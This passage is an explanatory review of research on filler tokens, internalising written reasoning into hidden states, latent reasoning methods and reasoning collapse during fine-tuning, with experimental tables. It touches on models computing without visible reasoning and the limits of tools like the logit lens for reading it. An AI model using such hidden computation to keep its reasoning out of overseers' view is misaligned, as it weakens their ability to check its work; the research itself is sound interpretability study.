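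Brauer and colleagues first measured how much attention the answer position gives to each part of the prompt. That position gives 70–90% to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler, leaving about 20% for everything else. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, attention to the question peaks at 16%, in layer 40. With filler, attention to the question in that layer falls to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred.

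The dots in turn attend to the question and to earlier dots, so information can reach the answer in two stages, first from the question to the dots and then from the dots to the answer. But attention weights show only where a position reads from, not what information it reads.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the hidden states contain. This method takes the step that turns the final layer's hidden state into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. Suppose the model is adding the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). If the most likely number at a dot is 74, the model has probably retrieved the number for tungsten.

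On sums of two facts that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, the lens gave the following results at the best combination of layer and position for each number:

| Number | Where it was clearest | Questions where it was the top number |
|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 79% |
| Second fact (6) | A later dot, layer 51 | 58% |
| Sum (80) | The answer position, layer 59 | 88% |

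When the model answered wrongly, the two facts were still present but their sum was usually missing, so the model had evidently found both facts and failed to add them. Across the filler region, the sum was among the two strongest numbers for 22% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones.

### Transplanting the filler

A number can be present in a hidden state without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues therefore copied the KV cache at the filler positions from one question to another and checked whether the answer changed.

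Suppose the model has to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, which gives 128. In a second run, the donor, it has to add 93 to the atomic number of silicon, 14, which gives 107. The experimenters then repeat the Mozart run but replace the keys and values at the dots with those from the silicon run. The question is still about Mozart. If the answer position reads the fact from the dots, 107 should become more likely.

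With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of the 500 pairs. For systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value instead of recalling it, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of those cases, but only 6% of the time to the donor's answer.

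The filler positions therefore affect the result but don't determine it alone. The answer position can still attend to the original question, and a transplant that conflicts with the question may simply disrupt the calculation.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether individual positions matter. They used sums of two facts with 50 dots (53 filler positions including the label) and paired questions that differed only in the first fact. Transplanting all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 where the logit lens had found the first fact moved it up 65, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12. The second fact gave a similar result with a different, partly overlapping set of positions. This is strong evidence that the logit lens identified states the model uses.

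### Recovering the steps without knowing them in advance

The logit lens tests looked for numbers that the experimenters already knew. Brauer and colleagues then built a procedure that receives only the hidden states at the filler positions:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model.
2. For each token, subtract its average probability over many questions at the same layer and position. This removes tokens that appear whatever the question is, such as formatting.
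3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what number or concept the first model was working with. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

The table shows how often the procedure recovered the intermediate result when the model had answered correctly. For sums of two facts, both had to be right.

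| Task | Model | Among the top two tokens | Among the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The 82–94% accuracy with a judge overstates how plainly the numbers appear, at least for sums of two facts. The lists often include names of elements, which help the judge pick out the right numbers. When Brauer and colleagues removed the words from DeepSeek V3's lists, the judge's accuracy fell from 82% to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still scored 39%, presumably because it can recall the atomic numbers of the elements named. On the equations, which use meaningless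 variable names, the judge added almost nothing, so the 82% there comes directly from the hidden states.

The procedure also relies on intermediate results that correspond to words or numbers in the vocabulary, which a plan or an intention may not do. The logit lens can't detect computation stored in directions that have no effect on token probabilities. Brauer and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple tasks of this kind, in models that are not hiding anything.

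### An ordinary pass spread over more positions

In one of the systems of equations, `bec` is 50, `cad` is twice `bec` minus 21, and the model has to find twice `cad` minus 29. The steps give 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find where DeepSeek V3 forms such values when it answers immediately, when it answers after 25 filler dots, and when it writes out its reasoning.

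Without filler, the values appear in sequence at the answer position, from the early steps in lower layers to the answer near the top. With dots as filler, they appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. So the computation over filler looks more like the model's usual single pass than like written reasoning with the words left out. Brauer and colleagues base this on averages over 500 problems from one task, and they don't claim that the model uses two different algorithms.

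The pattern fits the limit on depth, which dots can't remove. But if the steps still have to follow one another through the same layers, it is less obvious why 25 dots help so much. The extra positions may let the model hold several values without mixing them up, or give it several attempts at the same calculation. These experiments don't distinguish between those explanations.

### Results from thirteen models

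Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, again with ten solved examples and no written reasoning. The table shows accuracy on multi-step arithmetic and on multiplying two four-digit numbers, without filler and after counting to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
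| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

The effect of filler is harder to measure in the newest models in the study. GPT-5.5 solved over 98% of both sets without filler, which left almost no room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve from 62% to 92% on arithmetic with filler, but it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its responses despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones. The same selection raised Opus 4.5's score to 67%, compared with 57% when they prevented it from writing out reasoning. The improvement for Opus 4.6 is therefore not good evidence of a larger filler effect.

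They also tested whether filler helps a model follow a second instruction whose effect isn't visible in the filler. The prompt told Opus 4.5 to multiply, but to respond "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Counting to 100 raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, without making its other multiplications worse. It did not significantly help with two harder rules. The odd-product rule may need less hidden computation than it seems to, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit.

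### A gain that doesn't depend on reading the question

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of examples. Filler made of animal names reduced a newer Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from 91% to about zero, largely because the model stopped following the answer format. Filler can therefore change how a model responds as well as how much it can compute.

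One experiment separates these effects. It had Qwen3-235B multiply without any solved examples, and in one condition it blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The hidden states at the blocked filler were then the same for every problem, so they couldn't contain any part of the calculation. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with ordinary filler. With blocked filler it was 60.7%, which is almost all of the gain.

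Better accuracy after filler is therefore not enough to prove hidden computation. The filler may have helped by changing the distance between the question and the answer, or by changing how attention spreads over the prompt. In DeepSeek V3, the transplants show that such changes can't explain the whole effect, because the transplanted information was specific to a question. No one can run the same test on Claude or Gemini without access to their hidden states, so the evidence that these models compute at the filler positions is less direct.

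### Training a model on another model's filler

If Opus 4.5 can use filler and Qwen3-235B mostly can't, Qwen might learn to from Opus's examples. Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on Opus 4.5 responses, each of which was a count to 100 or a row of dots, followed by the answer to an arithmetic problem. They computed the loss either on the whole response or only on the tokens after "Answer:", and they tried training on all the problems and on only those that Opus 4.5 had solved.

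Qwen improved at arithmetic in every version but did equally well without filler. Baherwani and colleagues explain that the useful computation happens in Opus 4.5's hidden states, which the training text doesn't contain. Qwen could learn to copy the numbers from 1 to 100 without learning what Opus 4.5 computes while processing them.

The two masks probably gave nearly the same training signal, as with Pfau and colleagues' dots, because a count to 100 is just as predictable. In both versions, the loss on the answer could have trained the model to do useful computation at the filler positions, but the model seems to have lowered that loss by getting better at answering immediately.

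Reinforcement learning gave the same result. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen for correct products and applied the reward only to the answer tokens, so the filler positions again received gradients only from later positions. Training raised Qwen's accuracy on multiplication without examples from 42% to 67%. In a separate test on 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.2% without filler and 73.6% with it, a difference well within chance.

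An experiment on ordinary text had little more success. *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* (2026), a LessWrong report, describes fine-tuning four pretrained models on text in which every token appeared twice. The loss excluded predictions of the copies, so each model predicted the next real token at the copy, after one extra position of computation. Only a DeepSeek model improved, and only slightly. Adding loss on the copies made the results worse.

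Fine-tuning did work for Galashov and colleagues, but their pauses had their own embeddings. The LessWrong experiment repeated ordinary tokens and trained only a small set of added weights. Its author suspects that training so few weights, or training them too little, may have caused the failure.

### Why the ability appears without a loss aimed at it

Models don't need reinforcement learning on written reasoning to benefit from filler tokens. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both benefit from filler, and Brauer and colleagues describe them as models without such training. Kimi K2.5, which did have it, gains about as much as Kimi K2. Greenblatt found that even Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, gains from having the problem repeated, though that test didn't include filler. Reinforcement learning may still strengthen the ability in models whose developers keep their training secret, but the attempt with Qwen3-235B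 showed no sign of this.

Scale is a more likely explanation. In Greenblatt's tests, the strongest models gained most and the weakest gained nothing. Qwen3-235B's arithmetic results also suggest that a model needs some ability to solve a task before filler can help. But neither size nor skill is enough, since DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same arithmetic problems and only Sonnet improved. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* reports larger gains in smaller models, the opposite of Greenblatt's pattern. The best type and amount of filler varied between models in that study, which makes the comparison difficult, but its results are still a reason not to assume that the ability appears only at a certain size.

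Results from the OLMo-2 checkpoints suggest that the ability comes from pretraining, which fits the results from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Pretraining text has many places where the next token is easy to predict, such as numbered lists and repeated phrases, and where a model has capacity to spare, even though it has no exercises with 300 meaningless numbers before an answer. Losses on later, harder tokens could train the model to use that spare capacity to prepare for them. This would be pre-caching, which Wu and colleagues found more of in larger models.

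Circuit sharing could produce the same behaviour. Pretraining teaches the model to answer questions in a single pass. A dot after the question can read everything that the answer position can, so the model may begin the same computation there because the context is similar. Ordinary training also teaches the model to fetch useful results from earlier positions when it processes later ones. The logit lens results fit this account well, because the values at the dots follow the same order as in a pass without filler. But a model that had learned to pre-cache might show the same pattern.

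Researchers could tell the two apart by pretraining one model normally and another with the future-loss gradients blocked, then giving both the same filler. If the second model also improved with filler, and transplants showed that it used values computed at the dots, circuit sharing would be enough to explain the ability. The experiment might not require a very large model if the gains reported for smaller ones replicate.

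## Can written reasoning be moved into hidden states by withdrawing its loss?

In the 3SUM and parity experiments, models learned to compute at extra positions once training put a loss on suitable intermediate results. Internalisation uses such a loss temporarily. The model first learns to write out its reasoning, and developers then delete that reasoning bit by bit until only the answer is left to predict.

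### Deleting the steps of 12 × 34

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) tested this method on multiplication, writing every number with its last digit first. The question 12 × 34 becomes `2 1 × 4 3`. The reasoning is the two partial products, 48 and 360, written as `8 4 + 0 6 3`, and the answer, 408, is `8 0 4`. The table shows what the loss covers if each stage deletes one reasoning token.

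| Stage | Scored reasoning | Scored answer | Newly missing from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `8 4 + 0 6 3` | `8 0 4` | Nothing |
| 1 | `4 + 0 6 3` | `8 0 4` | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 2 | `+ 0 6 3` | `8 0 4` | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 3 | `0 6 3` | `8 0 4` | The plus sign |
| 4 | `6 3` | `8 0 4` | The zero that shifts the second product |
| 5 | `3` | `8 0 4` | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 6 | None | `8 0 4` | 1 × 3 = 3 |

If the question is $x$, the answer is $y$ and the reasoning tokens are $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the loss after deleting the first $s$ tokens is

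$$L_s = -\log p_\theta(z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m, y \mid x)$$

At stage 2, the text no longer contains 48. To predict the middle digit of the answer, the model has to add 4 and 6, but only the 6 is still in the text. The loss on that digit trains the model to supply the 4 from its hidden states. Each deletion removes only a small part like this, which is easier for the model to supply than the whole calculation would be.

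Masking the loss on `8 4` would not be enough, because the model could still read the two digits from its input, and training would not push it to compute them itself.

Each deletion also changes the training objective abruptly, which can ruin a run. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser after every deletion, because it keeps running averages of gradients from before the change. About 2% of the time, they also deleted at least one token more than the schedule required, so that the model had some practice at the next stage before it began. In their experiments, they deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data.

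### The first results

The table gives the percentage of products that GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, got completely right.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Internalisation | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The written reasoning for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, and the internalised model answered about 11 times as fast without it. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an additional model to predict the hidden states of a teacher that wrote out its reasoning. With the same GPT-2 model, this method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit numbers.

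Internalisation worked less well on GSM8K, where the steps differ from problem to problem. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Answers only | Internalisation | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

The two GPT-2 models kept about 60 to 70% of the benefit of written reasoning, Mistral 7B about 40%, and Phi-3 almost none.

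These results stood out in 2024 because GPT-4 got only 4% of four-digit products right when it had to answer immediately. Baherwani and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3 Flash showed that newer models can answer such problems immediately without any known training of this kind.

### Why direct training gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the smallest case in which internalisation works and direct training fails, and found it in a transformer with two layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. The model reached 100% accuracy with internalisation and less than 1% with direct training. A 12-layer model trained directly did no better.

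To see what the direct model lacked, they defined a running sum for each digit of the answer. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous digit, the running sum is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

The last digit of $\hat c_k$ is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

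| Answer digit | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit of the answer already depends on ten products. The directly trained model quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but it never learned the four in between. Those four digits still had a high loss and produced gradients, so the model had a training signal for them. The gradients led it to a solution that gets about 81% of individual digits right, and training could not improve on this.

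The internalised model had learned a different solution. In its first layer, attention heads pick out pairs of digits and store information about their product, both at positions in the question and at later ones. In the second layer, the position that predicts an answer digit collects the products for that digit. For instance, the position of the second number's third digit stores two of the products needed for the third digit of the answer. Those products don't help predict what comes next in the question, so storing them there looks like pre-caching. But Bai and colleagues did not block any gradients, so circuit sharing could account for part of this storage.

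### A loss on the running sum

Bai and colleagues then got the same small model to multiply without showing it any written reasoning. They attached a linear probe to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the probes, together with the model, to output the running sum at the position that predicts each answer digit:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h - \hat c_k\big)^2$$

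Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss, $z_k^h$ is the output of the probe on head $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99%. The model learned the digits at both ends first and then worked inwards.

The added loss determined the layer and position where the running sum appears. Although it applied to nothing earlier, the first layer again learned to pick out digit pairs at earlier positions, much as in the internalised model. A loss on one well-chosen quantity was enough to train the computation leading up to it. But this requires knowing the right quantity in advance, which is easy for multiplication and hard for most reasoning.

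Transformers can learn multiplication from answers alone, as Wu and colleagues' ordinary model did with five-digit numbers. Its training data included shorter numbers, whereas Deng and colleagues used only full-length ones. Deng and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of short and long problems. Short problems may partly replace written steps, since 12 × 4 is both a problem itself and a step in solving 12 × 34.

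*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

### What has been proved about parity

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why temporary losses help. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them, but the model isn't told which $k$. This is hard to learn from answers because a nearly correct selection does no better than chance. If the model has found 15 of 16 relevant numbers, their product still matches the answer only half the time.

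The written reasoning multiplies the relevant numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. With $k = 16$ relevant numbers, the tree has eight products at the lowest level, then four, two and one. Each stage of training replaces one more level of the tree with zeros. The zeros occupy the same positions in the sequence as the products they replace, so they also serve as extra positions for parallel computation.

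| Stage | Products replaced by zeros | Products with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 (the answer) |

The loss at each stage is the squared error on the products that remain in the text. At stage 1, the first layer learns which pair of inputs to multiply at each position from the loss at that position. At stage 2, the eight lowest products are removed from the text and no longer have a loss, but the first layer still computes them at the same positions, which are now blank. The second layer learns to read them from the hidden states there.

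Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns the task in $\log_2 k$ stages, each taking one gradient step on a batch of slightly more than $n^2$ examples. An earlier theorem shows that when a model is trained on answers alone with gradients of limited precision, no method that uses a number of examples and steps polynomial in $n$ is guaranteed to do meaningfully better than guessing. Written reasoning therefore greatly reduces the data required, and the model keeps that benefit after it stops writing the reasoning out.

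The proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer. Only the attention weights are trained, and they are rounded to whole numbers after each step. Fixed gates assign one layer to each level of the tree, and a special attention mask restricts each product to information from lower levels. The model therefore has to learn which numbers to combine, but the levels and the layer that handles each one are built in. In an experiment with 30 inputs, 16 of them relevant, the loss jumped each time zeros replaced another level, then fell back. The final model got every test example right.

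### Does the model repeat the written steps internally?

In that proof, each layer carries out one level of the written reasoning, but only because the gates force it to. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers without this constraint.

Most of their tasks involve counting modulo some number. If a counter modulo 7 starts at 0 and receives the inputs 3, 5 and 6, it passes through the states 3, 1 and 0. The model takes 15 to 25 inputs and must output the final state. The researchers compared training on the final state alone, training on all the states, and internalisation, which starts with all the states and deletes them from the front. The loss covered only the states, since no model could predict the random inputs.

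Across 30 runs per setting, four-layer models failed when trained on the final state alone and succeeded when trained on all the states. Internalisation had intermediate results. Each run either reached high accuracy or stayed near chance, and about a third succeeded in one comparison, on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7.

A model that repeated 25 written steps one after another in its hidden states would need about 25 layers, but some runs succeeded with a single layer. With roughly the same total number of parameters, a few wide layers worked better than many narrow ones, and models with 25 layers did badly. More attention heads also helped. The models seem to have learned shortcuts that combine many inputs at once.

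Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a result about parity that shows how such a shortcut can form. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the written reasoning updates the parity after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each stage of deletion makes their one-layer transformer attend to one more bit. By the end, it adds up all four bits, gets 3, and outputs 1 because 3 is odd. This matches the answer from the written reasoning, but the model doesn't compute the intermediate parities.

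Shortcuts can fail on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers tested the counters on inputs skewed towards larger numbers, the models that wrote out every state remained accurate in nearly all cases, but many internalised models did not. Accuracy on these inputs fell steadily as training deleted more states. Their explanation is that a model that writes out every state only has to add two numbers at a time, while an internalised model has to reduce a large sum in one step and may learn to do this only for sums common in training.

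Counters modulo 11 and 13 were also harder to internalise than counters modulo 14, 15 or 16. A possible reason is that a counter modulo 14 can be split into smaller counters modulo 2 and modulo 7 that run in parallel, but 11 and 13 are prime, so their counters can't be split this way.

### Latent steps without a loss of their own

Internalisation, like filler, is limited by the number of layers. Latent reasoning removes this limit. Coconut, a method from December 2024, uses the top hidden state at one position as the input at the next, in place of a word. After a few latent steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

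Because the top hidden state is also an input to the next position, the gradient from the answer's loss can pass back through it and train the entire stack, including the last layer. In an ordinary transformer, later losses can't reach the last layer this way.

Coconut's training resembles internalisation, except that latent steps replace the deleted text. The loss covers the remaining text and the answer but not the latent steps, and it doesn't specify what each latent step should do.

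Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that moving written reasoning into hidden states by withdrawing its loss makes training unstable. Coconut's accuracy on school mathematics problems generally rose as they increased the number of latent steps from one to four, but collapsed to 12.5% with five. The latent vectors in the failed model had become nearly identical. When the researchers translated these vectors into their closest tokens, they found mostly numbers, and information about whether to add, subtract or multiply had almost disappeared.

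### A loss on each latent step

Later methods give the latent steps their own training signal. CODI trains a model both to write out its reasoning and to reason in latent steps, and pulls the hidden states from the latent version towards those from the written one. This provides a target for the reasoning as a whole, but doesn't match each latent step to a particular written one.

Wei and colleagues make that assignment. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives the latent vector $z_k$ and has to write out step $k$ of the reasoning, for example 12 × 3 = 36. The added loss is

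$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,t-1})$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$ and $\phi$ are the decoder's weights. The gradient passes through $z_k$ into the main model, so $z_k$ has to contain enough information to reconstruct its step. After training the decoder is no longer needed, though it can still give a rough translation of each latent step.

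The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that each model solved. The loss on each step can be added to either Coconut or CODI.

| Training | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Internalisation | 30.1 | 19.0 | – | – |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | – | – |
| Coconut with a loss on each step | 44.8 | 42.2 | – | – |
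| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| CODI with a loss on each step | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 | 71.7 |

The loss on each step added eight to nine points to Coconut, but only 0.6 to 3.4 to CODI, which already had a signal from the written reasoning. It also prevented the collapse, and Coconut remained stable with eight latent steps, the most tested.

Wei and colleagues emphasise that latent reasoning beat written reasoning on GPT-2, but it did not do so on larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning was still 7.6 points ahead. The two largest models used about half as many latent positions as the 1B model, which may account for some of the difference.

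Generalisation was better here than in the counting experiments. On three other collections of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.2% with CODI and the step loss, and 62.6% with written reasoning. Most of the gain came from one collection of simple word problems, and there was no gain on the version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, extend the approach to questions about images. They too report that latent steps without supervision tend to become meaningless and make training unstable. Their method adds three losses:

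- The forward loss trains a decoder to write the next step of the reasoning from the current latent vector.
- The backward loss trains the decoder, given an earlier written step, to produce a hidden state that points in the same direction as the latent vector.
- The internal loss trains a small network to predict each latent vector from the one before.

These losses do not all train the latent vectors equally. The backward loss has a stop-gradient on the latent vector, so it directly trains only the decoder. It can affect the main model only by changing the decoder, through which the forward loss passes. The internal loss trains only the earlier vector in each pair. Hu and colleagues report better results than CODI and SIM-CoT on eight benchmarks, with as few as three latent steps. They also report answers about ten times as fast as with written reasoning.

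### The order and speed of deletion

Deng and colleagues deleted reasoning from the front. When they deleted it from the end instead, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication collapsed during training and never fully recovered. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, so the model can do the missing work only at the few positions between the remaining reasoning and the answer. When the first steps are deleted, the model can spread their work across the whole question.

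Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern on the counters where deletion from the front succeeded in about a third of runs. When they deleted from the end instead, every run failed. They explain the difference by where the model has to jump over the missing states. With deletion from the front, the jump always happens directly after the inputs. With deletion from the end, it moves to a new position at every stage, so the model has to keep relearning it. Neither this explanation nor the previous one applies to a simple feedforward network that receives the intermediate results as extra inputs in fixed places. Such a network learned a parity of 12 bits even though the researchers blanked out the last results first.

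Deleting too quickly also caused failures. On seven-digit multiplication, training worked when Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, but not when they deleted 16. It also failed if they left out either the optimiser resets or the occasional early deletions. Yet Huang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model successfully while removing about half of the remaining steps at each stage. The steps removed in each stage can run in parallel in a single layer, which suggests that the safe speed depends less on the number of tokens than on how much extra depth the model needs to replace them. Their model was built to fit the task, though, so this may not hold for ordinary transformers.

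A slow schedule does not guarantee success. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. GPT-2 Small never fully internalised eleven-digit multiplication, although with part of the reasoning still written it got over 70% right at four times the usual speed. Wei and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B scored almost ten points lower after internalisation than after training on answers alone, and they cite earlier reports that gradual deletion makes larger models forget what they already know.

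A schedule may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained counters on a random mixture of all the stages, with a token in each prompt specifying how much reasoning to write. The same model could answer directly or write out every state. When it wrote out every state, it regained much of the accuracy on skewed inputs that the models trained by gradual deletion had lost.

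## In fine-tuning, what happens when the loss skips the reasoning or the answer?

Internalisation deliberately removes written reasoning a few tokens at a time. Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove it unintentionally, because many instruction datasets contain only questions and responses, with no separate reasoning. Anyone who fine-tunes a reasoning model on such data has to decide what to put in place of the missing reasoning and whether to include that replacement in the loss.

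### Four formats for missing reasoning

Reasoning models usually enclose their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, which together form a reasoning block. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four such models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each response gave an explanation and then the answer, but had no reasoning block. They compared four formats:

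| Format | Between question and response | Loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| No-think | Nothing | Question and response |
| Empty-think | An empty reasoning block | Question, tags and response |
| Masked-think | An empty reasoning block | Question and response |
| Response-only | An empty reasoning block | Response |

After 2,000 training steps, they tested each model on 256 chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K problems and 256 programming tasks. They counted a response as having reasoning only if its reasoning block was complete and not empty. They call the disappearance of reasoning during fine-tuning "reasoning-trace collapse". Each cell below gives the percentage of chemistry responses with reasoning, then the percentage of correct answers.

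| Model | Before | No-think | Empty-think | Masked-think | Response-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 / 29 | 0 / 52 | 0 / 54 | 81 / 43 | 83 / 45 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 / 34 | 0 / 54 | 0 / 51 | 75 / 44 | 82 / 50 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 / 32 | 0 / 55 | 71 / 43 | 62 / 42 | 54 / 39 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 / 24 | 59 / 20 | 62 / 23 | 62 / 21 | 71 / 32 |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning in chemistry under both no-think and empty-think, yet their accuracy rose by 17 to 25 points. Anyone who checked only the answers would have called the fine-tuning a success. Under empty-think, Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning in only about 10% of its chemistry responses after 400 steps, and in none by step 700. When the loss left out the tags, both models reasoned at least as often as before.

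Some models also lost reasoning on school mathematics, which the training data did not cover. The same measures for GSM8K were:

| Model | Before | No-think | Empty-think | Masked-think | Response-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98 / 95 | 96 / 96 | 60 / 80 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 |
| Nemotron-7B | 100 / 95 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 93 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 94 / 86 | 59 / 70 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 72 | 99 / 78 |
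| Olmo-3-7B | 100 / 97 | 45 / 41 | 80 / 75 | 69 / 65 | 53 / 50 |

Programming was less affected, except that Llama-R1-8B's reasoning rate on it fell from 91% to 69% under no-think. Twist and colleagues also saw collapse in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and in Qwen3-8B when they trained it on mathematics or code instead of chemistry. The collapse was often worst in the subject used for training.

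### Why a scored empty block teaches a model to skip reasoning

In the empty-think format, the closing tag comes immediately after the opening tag. A reasoning model would normally start reasoning there, so at first it gives the closing tag a very low probability. If that probability is 0.001, the loss on the closing tag is 6.9, far more than the loss on a typical word of the response. Every training example repeats this correction, so the model soon learns to close the block immediately, which leaves no reasoning in the block when the model generates its own text.

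Masked-think removes the loss on that choice. The empty block stays in the input, so the loss on the response trains the model to answer well after an empty block, but no loss directly trains it to write one. The mask matters because the closing tag is very improbable at first. By contrast, masking the filler made little difference when Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on counts to 100, which the model could already predict easily.

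No-think creates the same problem without any tags. The response begins where the model would have opened a reasoning block, so the loss on the first word of the response trains the model not to open one. A mask could prevent this only by also excluding that first word from the loss.

This argument covers only the direct gradient. The loss on the response can still change how readily the model reasons, through the shared weights. The argument also fails to predict some results. When the loss included the empty block, Llama-R1-8B kept more of its chemistry reasoning than when it didn't, and Olmo-3-7B likewise kept more of its reasoning on GSM8K.

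Olmo-3-7B also failed differently from the other models. Its template supplies the opening tag of the reasoning block, and after no-think training the model usually ended its GSM8K responses without closing the block. Training on real reasoning did not help. When Twist and colleagues filled the blocks with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, the other three models reasoned in at least 98% of their chemistry responses, but Olmo-3-7B finished its reasoning in only 24%.

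### Skipped reasoning is not necessarily hidden reasoning

The chemistry responses contain an explanation before the answer, so a model that leaves its reasoning block empty can still work out the answer in the explanation. Twist and colleagues measured whether the reasoning block was present, so their results do not show whether reasoning moved from text into hidden states.

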